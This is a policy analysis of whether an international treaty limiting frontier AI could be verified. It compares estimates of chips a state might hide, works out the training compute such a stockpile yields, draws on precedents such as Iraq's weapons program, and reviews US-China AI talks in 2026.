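| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 | About 0.05 to 2.3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 | Chips that a full monitoring program would miss |
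| AI Futures Project, range | About 200,000 to 2.8 million, if the stock is 200 million | 0.1 to 1.4 percent | Chips that China could divert around the start of a deal |
| AI Futures Project, scenario | About 500,000 | 0.25 percent | One hidden project in an imagined future |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About 3 percent of the 2025 stock at the median | Chips smuggled to China through 2025, with no treaty |

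MIRI acknowledges that its figure is a guess, and the top of its range is 50 times the bottom, which fairly reflects how little anyone knows. Some owners might hide chips before the agreement began. Someone could also try to pool chips made for other uses, such as gaming, although MIRI thinks inspectors would be quite likely to notice that. MIRI expects the hidden stock to shrink as inspectors keep searching and chips wear out, but it knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips fail.

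In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed forecasts about AI, released *AI 2040*, a plan for a treaty between the United States and China. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

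In the story, the two countries control the supply of new chips, trace the old ones through sales records and move them to licensed data centers that both can inspect. The forecasters estimated how much computing power China could hold back without the United States getting clear proof of a violation, assuming that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments were competent. They gave an 80 percent chance that the amount would be between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power.

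Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the forecasters' range, so it looks more like a cautious upper figure than their best guess. Their median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 percent of a world stock of 200 million.

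The hidden project in the story has only about a third of that median, roughly 500,000. The forecasters note that the median doesn't account for outsiders later detecting the project, which may explain some of the gap. They also say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain quite uncertain.

MIRI's range is much lower in absolute terms, but the world had far fewer chips when MIRI made its guess. Epoch AI's figures imply about 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and the AI Futures story assumes about nine times as many by the start of 2029. As shares of the world total, the two ranges overlap almost completely. This overlap is mild reassurance that neither range is far too high or too low, though both groups favor a treaty and neither could test its estimate.

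The best evidence of actual leakage comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China despite the restrictions by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

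Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first started with indictments and news reports, which alleged the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, including $2.5 billion worth of servers in a single case. The researchers lowered this total to account for claims that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that the authorities and journalists had discovered about a quarter of all smuggling, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to trade, which gave about 700,000.

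Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a study from an American security think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the think tank thought the data were probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips, but can't prove it.

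Epoch AI's median is higher than the top of MIRI's range, but MIRI is not necessarily too optimistic, because the smugglers had an easier task than a treaty violator would. They had to deceive exporters and American officials, but once the chips were in China, selling them was legal and no inspector was going to count them. Many of the chips were also spread among different buyers, so the total does not show that any single project could collect 660,000.

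The smuggling matters more for the first count of existing chips. If the United States tried to trace smuggled chips through sales records, it would be led to a company in another country. China would have to report where the chips had gone, and American inspectors would have trouble telling whether its list was complete.

### What 500,000 hidden chips could train

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers never get the full rated speed out of their chips, so suppose that a hidden project with 500,000 of them manages 40 percent over 100 days:

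500,000 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations

That is about three and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading system that the American company xAI released in July 2025. It is also 1,700 times the limit in the draft agreement, and the project would pass that limit in under an hour and a half. In the AI Futures story, these chips would be only 0.25 percent of the world's stock.

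| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 4 years |
| 500,000 | 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | About 1 month |
| 1.5 million | 5.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | About 10 days |

The results could be several times higher under other assumptions. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days, roughly three times as many per chip as estimated above. Part of the difference may come from 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast on the H100. At that rate per chip, the 500,000 chips would perform about 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A hidden program could perform fewer if its chips were older or had slow connections between them.

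So a hidden project of this size could probably match a system from 2025 in raw computing power. It could still fall far behind, because other developers would keep advancing. In the AI Futures story, about half the world's stock of chips, or 100 million H100-equivalents, goes to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the hidden project has. Developers also need chips for the many experiments before a big training run, and a project that spends 100 days on one run has no chips left to test its next ideas.

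The gap would grow if the hidden stock stayed the same size. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total computing power grew at that rate, a hidden share of 0.25 percent would shrink to 0.1 percent after one year and less than 0.02 percent after three.

All of this assumes that lawful projects keep growing. They would under the AI Futures plan, in which the two governments let computing power increase in monitored data centers, partly so that a hidden project falls behind. Under MIRI's agreement, nobody may train a more capable system. Lawful projects would then stand still, and even slow progress could eventually put a hidden project in the lead. A stricter treaty could therefore withstand less undetected cheating, although MIRI would reply that continued lawful progress is itself dangerous.

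### How long a hidden project would take

The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off a rapid and decisive advance in AI, according to Astral Codex Ten. In one branch of the story, a Chinese project apparently reaches superintelligence around 2044. Without the treaty, companies in the story would have reached it in 2030, very soon after the restrictions took hold.

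The forecasters estimate that the hidden project would need a little over a decade to finish what the open industry was about to complete, because computing power is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. With a two-hundredth of the industry's chips, the project would need two centuries to do a year of the industry's work if progress were strictly proportional to computing power. The estimate therefore already assumes that the project does much better than its share of chips would suggest.

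The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. RAND reports that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace it would halve 15 times in a decade, and a task would then need about 1/33,000 of the chips it needed at the start. If research slowed to a third of that pace, as MIRI guesses it might without the field's top 500 people, it would halve five times. The 500,000 chips could then do what 16 million could have done when the treaty began. At a tenth of the old pace, they could do the work of about 1.4 million.

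The old pace probably won't hold steady for a decade, and some of the gains may appear only in systems too large for a hidden project to train. But these figures show that a treaty's margin of safety depends heavily on restricting research, which is the hardest part to check. The AI Futures plan assumes that algorithms will spread. It would make companies publish their research and get most of its progress from additional chips, which a covert project cannot copy. MIRI would ban the research, which leaves a hidden project less outside work to use but requires inspectors to find research that might need only a few chips.

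A hidden project might need less than a decade if governments sign the treaty after AI systems have learned to do most AI research, because it could start with copies of those systems. The AI Futures forecasters consider covert projects much more worrying in that case.

A long project also gives outsiders more time to find it. The forecasters are very confident that no such project exists by 2040 in their story, because better lie detectors and ways of monitoring chips would have revealed it. They are less sure about what would happen without these inventions, but still think someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips. The inventions may not arrive. Polygraphs are about a century old, and Scher notes that scientists have still not established that they are reliable for screening staff.

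MIRI discusses reducing the uncertainty by having international authorities run a closely supervised project of their own. They would give it only as many chips as they thought a violator could have hidden, then see how far it got. MIRI has mixed feelings about this. The project could resemble a company hiring people to break into its own computers, or it could mean that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff" by building the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

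## Which kind would a covert AI program be?

The estimate that a hidden project would need a decade or more assumes a treaty whose inspectors have traced nearly all the chips outside the project. A government could also run a secret AI project with no treaty in force or under a treaty that nobody checks, or it could openly break out of a treaty. For each of these settings, the table applies the five questions that distinguish state secrecy from concealment from a treaty regime.

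| Question | Classified project, no treaty | Treaty without inspectors | Treaty with chip accounting and inspections | Breakout from that treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an agreement forbid the program? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the state has lawfully withdrawn |
| Does an outside body have a right to inspect? | No | No | Yes, at declared sites and some suspected ones | On paper, until the state expels the inspectors |
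| Do outsiders control key inputs? | Partly for the United States, more so for China | The same | Yes, because inspectors count new chips at the factory | New chips, but not those already in the country |
| What follows discovery? | Rivals speed up, spy or sabotage | Protests, perhaps the end of the treaty | Sanctions, perhaps force | Others know almost at once and have to act before the project finishes |
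| Can the state mobilize? | Yes | Largely, under commercial cover | Only as far as inspectors will not notice | Yes, with what it already has |
| Nearest precedent | Manhattan Project, early Soviet bomb | Soviet biological weapons | Iraq, but with better inspections | Iraq's rush in 1990, Germany from March 1935 |

### Secrecy without a treaty

Without a treaty, a classified national AI project would be a straightforward case of state secrecy. Epoch AI recounts that in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI its top recommendation. The government could move researchers to closed sites and make suppliers serve the project first, and no foreign official could demand an inspection.

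The project would have trouble hiding its existence. The version Epoch AI analyzes would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average and about 24 times what the lines to Oak Ridge could deliver. But the project could still keep its methods and progress secret.

China could not buy chips as freely as the United States could. It faces American export controls without having signed any treaty, much as Pakistan did. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says the best chip China can buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to a Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). American rules of November 16, 2026, also limit Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centers.

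China has much more industry than Pakistan had, so the controls may matter less. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's controls, so his estimate is weak evidence, but the lack of orders suggests China is willing to accept worse chips for a while to stop depending on American ones.

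A government that started a secret AI project and later signed a treaty would have to declare the project or violate the treaty. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this might change as governments recognized what was at stake. If a treaty were signed after such facilities existed, at least one government would face that choice from the start.

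### A ban that nobody checks

If governments banned frontier training but sent no inspectors, a large state could probably sign the treaty and expand its program behind a civilian cover story, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The cover would be even better for an AI program, since a data center that trains forbidden systems looks much like one that answers customers' questions.

The precedent fits some states better than others. Private companies do most frontier AI work in the United States, and they have foreign customers, shareholders, and employees who talk to reporters. A company might refuse to join a forbidden project, as German chemical firms did in the 1920s. A ban without verification would therefore restrain an open country more than a closed one, and the open country's government would have a good reason not to sign.

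### Why the program might resemble Iraq's

Under a treaty with chip accounting and inspections, a covert program would be in Iraq's position on all five questions, and in some ways a worse one. Iraq found firms in Yugoslavia, West Germany and Japan that would sell it equipment for Tarmiya. But a government that wanted many advanced chips would have very few companies to approach, and inspectors would be counting what those companies made.

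A violation would also be easier to prove. Iraq could claim that Tarmiya made transformers, but the draft by Scher and colleagues mostly avoids arguments about purpose. Any cluster above the limit outside a monitored facility breaks the agreement, and the draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. A government could not evade the limit by spreading its chips among several buildings, because the definition of a cluster includes chips that work together over a network. The Acheson-Lilienthal report similarly proposed in 1946 to make any nationally run enrichment plant a violation, whatever its purpose.

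The penalties could be severe. The draft starts with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, but countries could escalate to other means of disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one superintelligence built outside the agreement to that of a mass nuclear exchange. Governments that agreed would presumably take greater risks to stop such a project than they took to stop Iraq's enrichment program.

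Hiding might hinder an AI program even more than it hindered Iraq's. Iraq's engineers struggled to make their machines work at all, whereas the United States and China already know how to train frontier systems. Their progress depends heavily on how many chips they can run, and a hidden project has to run fewer.

The comparison fits best if the violator is neither the United States nor China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition they propose would try to prevent this by denying chips and chipmaking equipment to any state outside it. A country with no chip industry that had to smuggle its hardware would be about as exposed as Libya was.

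### Why a great power is different

The United States and China are the two governments whose cheating would matter most, and they are also the hardest to punish. Narang lists both among the states that sprinted to a bomb because nobody could stop them. Sanctions on either would badly hurt the countries that imposed them, and an air raid on a data center in either could start a nuclear war.

The draft agreement gives them further protection. Its Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, approves challenge inspections (visits to suspect sites) and must agree unanimously before taking any new action. A suspected government could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own territory, as the Soviet Union could veto Security Council action on biological weapons. Scher and colleagues instead emphasize each side's own intelligence gathering, which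 their agreement explicitly supports.

So the main penalty for a great power would probably be that the other one left the agreement and resumed the race. That would deter a government that thought the race would end in disaster for everyone, but not one that expected to win.

A great power has a big advantage over Iraq in the chips it already owns, but a much smaller one in making more, even if it has a chip industry at home. To avoid the inspectors in its existing factories, it would have to build another in secret. It would then have to either do without the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits or use machines whose absence somebody would notice.

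Those existing chips are the best reason to doubt the comparison with Iraq. Iraq started its enrichment program with nothing, whereas a great power could buy chips openly for years and set some aside before the treaty began. Germany in 1927 is a closer precedent. Its army had kept illegal rifles but had little ammunition and few ways to get more unnoticed. Similarly, the owner of hidden chips could replace few of them as they aged and failed.

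This does not reassure Scher and colleagues, who point out that the absolute number of missing chips matters even if new production soon makes it a tiny share of the total. They want governments to track down the existing stock. They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because each side would assume the other was holding some back, which could destroy an agreement even if both were honest.

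A lawful AI industry could also hide an unlawful project. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so many other organizations have an innocent reason to own chips, hire engineers and build data centers. A covert project could pose as one of them, as the Soviet program did when it hid behind a pharmaceutical organization.

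But no foreign inspector had a right to enter the Soviet organization's sites. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, so that they could tell whether the chips were training new systems or running old ones. The industry would then hide a covert program's purchases and staff well but its computation poorly. A violator that moved the computation to an undeclared site would still have to hide the building, its power supply and its chips.

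A harder objection to answer is that AI systems may replace researchers, leaving a project with fewer people who might defect or be missed. One reply is that these systems would occupy hidden chips that could otherwise be used for training, so a project short of chips would remain short of them. It might still make rapid progress, because some discoveries greatly reduce the computation needed in a single step. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. After another discovery of that size, 500,000 hidden chips could do what 3.6 million did before.

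Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty mainly limits training. If governments adopted it only after existing systems could do most AI research, they would also have to control how people used those systems, which would require more invasive checks. A violator of an early treaty would depend on people, as Iraq did, as well as on chips, while a violator of a late one might depend only on chips.

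A great power cheating on an early and well-inspected treaty would thus face limits on its scale like Iraq's, but it would have much less to fear from being caught. Which matters more depends on how many chips the inspectors missed. With 10,000 hidden chips, the government could withstand being caught, but its program would still have achieved little. With a million or more, the program might get far enough that the weak penalties would matter more than the limits on scale.

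### What the project would leave behind

Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 how large an openly mobilized American project could become, based on spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of the country's annual output, or about $122 billion in today's terms. Apollo took about twice that share, or $244 billion. With Apollo's level of spending, the project could buy enough chips over three years for a training run of about 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

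Epoch AI also made an estimate based on the market. It projected that US spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year without any national project. If the government combined most of that hardware, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. After considering power supplies, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations was possible by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time of the estimate.

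Epoch AI doesn't think power would be the main obstacle. American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, more than the project would need. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, much as Groves's officers used their AAA rating. Epoch AI estimates the power plants would cost about $8 billion, a small part of the budget.

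These figures are estimates of what might be possible, not a prediction. Epoch AI warns that a war over Taiwan, which might lead the government to start such a project, could also cut off its supply of chips. Money also cannot shorten all the experiments and trial runs that come before a very large training run. These may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than its developers expected.

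Even so, the open project would have 54 times as many chips as a hidden one with 500,000. Lack of money would not explain the gap, since 500,000 H100s would cost about $16 billion at 2025 prices, which a large government could easily afford. Like Iraq's program, a covert AI project would have money but few ways to spend it.

Besides chips, the project would lose the advantages of working openly. An open developer can advertise jobs, call the manufacturer when a batch of chips fails, and sell access to one system to help pay for the next. It can also build quickly. Epoch AI notes that xAI put up its first Colossus data center in just over four months, when even 16 months would have been very impressive for such a project. Building that fast requires hundreds of deliveries and contractors who know what they are building.

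The loss would grow if lawful development continued. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, a government that secretly matched the record site on the day a treaty began and then added nothing would have about one thirty-fifth of the new record three years later.

### Whether the deal would hold

Some critics doubt that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan for a treaty, would last. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the project's scenario, objects that the plan explains how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would settle disagreements about it, and asks whether the plan is to hold a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the scenario, a Chinese company develops a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe,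 but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban.

One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. That is a fair defense of the plan as a goal, but a less convincing reason for a government to sign, because a government deciding whether to make its economy vulnerable will want to know the rules first.

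The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. The plan assumes that China fears falling behind, but he puts the American lead in AI at only about eight months and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. The author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Both may be right. If so, the treaty has the best chance when the two countries agree about who is behind, and they do not seem to agree in 2026.

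The plan's main protection against cheating is "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each government could destroy the other's data-center chips but would lose its own in return. The critic compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles. No such warning exists for dangerous AI development, and the experts who would have to judge it often disagree. A government might also use the threat for other reasons. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than the American economy, China could gain from an exchange that destroyed both countries' stocks.

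Strong inspections also have a political drawback. The plan would let governments monitor most AI use through taps on data center cables, and the critic fears that they could then read almost everything people and companies do with AI. The author said that the plan could still work if a much larger share of use were private. Inspectors would then have fewer records to check, so the parties would have to give up some certainty about each other to give users more privacy.

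### Chips that a government could seize

Scher and colleagues worry that if their draft treaty collapsed, any remaining monitored chips could be used in an AI race. The draft lets owners keep their chips to run existing AI systems, so a government that decided to defy the agreement might finish its AI program before others could respond. If states instead scrapped the chips and dismantled the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues kept the chips because existing AI systems are economically valuable, and they hope that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement will be enough.

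The AI Futures plan would leave a government many more chips to seize, because it lets the stock grow. If a government took over 50 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the story, it would have 100 times as many as the story's hidden project. If the work could be divided perfectly, it could do in one day what that project does in 100. A government willing to break the treaty might therefore do best to obey it for years while its lawful data centers grew, and seize them when it was ready.

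A covert AI program could also combine the two methods. A small hidden team could work on algorithms with few chips, then test them at full scale only after the government seized the monitored data centers. Iraq's rushed bomb of 1990 would have similarly combined inspected fuel with a secret design.

Seizing the chips would not guarantee success. Every other party would know where the data centers were, which would make them easier to attack than a hidden site. If inspectors had required slow connections between groups of chips, engineers would have to replace those connections before a large training run. The work could also run late, as Iraq's rush did by months. But a breakout that takes weeks leaves much less time to respond effectively than one that takes a year.

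Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan disagreed about how to reduce this risk. One pointed out that the plan holds back algorithms while the number of chips keeps rising, so a single discovery that made algorithms more efficient would have a larger effect than it would with fewer chips. Another preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which he thought could often gain 15 to 30 years. Restricting chips would make a breakout less dangerous, but a hidden cluster would still become more dangerous as algorithms improved. To prevent both, a treaty would have to limit chips and research together, as Scher and colleagues propose.

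Keeping new methods secret from the public would not stop the two main parties, the United States and China, from using them covertly. A commenter suggested doing this while placing Chinese officials in American AI laboratories and vice versa. Someone else replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it in a covert project. The deal would survive only if each government feared the technology enough to avoid using it even when nobody could check.

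### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of the current talks between the United States and China concern a treaty of this kind. Officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), an announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it simply a dialogue on AI and adds that the two sides will set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents.

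On November 10, Bessent said he expected the governments to use the next round of talks to compare ways of testing advanced systems before release and to try to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date of that round as November 27.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Biological Weapons Convention at least had a written text. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out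 that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns the use of AI in war, so a government that secretly trained a frontier system would not violate it.

Meanwhile, the competition over chips has continued. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the American rules of November 16. Export controls helped support the ban Iraq faced, but the controls on chips exist without a ban, and China sees them as an attempt to hold it back. They may make a treaty harder to reach, and they give China a reason to build the separate chip supply that inspectors would later have to cover.

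An incident channel and shared testing methods could still be a start. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and trust. But Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Influential Chinese experts do not want a general slowdown either. In *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports on a Hong Kong forum held after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for more caution on November 30. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that China should restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation,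 with safety standards and mandatory incident reports.

Under an agreement on Gong's model, a government could openly train as large a system as it liked, with its whole economy behind the project. It would break the rules only by concealing an accident or a failed safety test. Inspectors couldn't detect either by looking for power lines or missing chips, so other governments would depend almost entirely on witnesses willing to talk.
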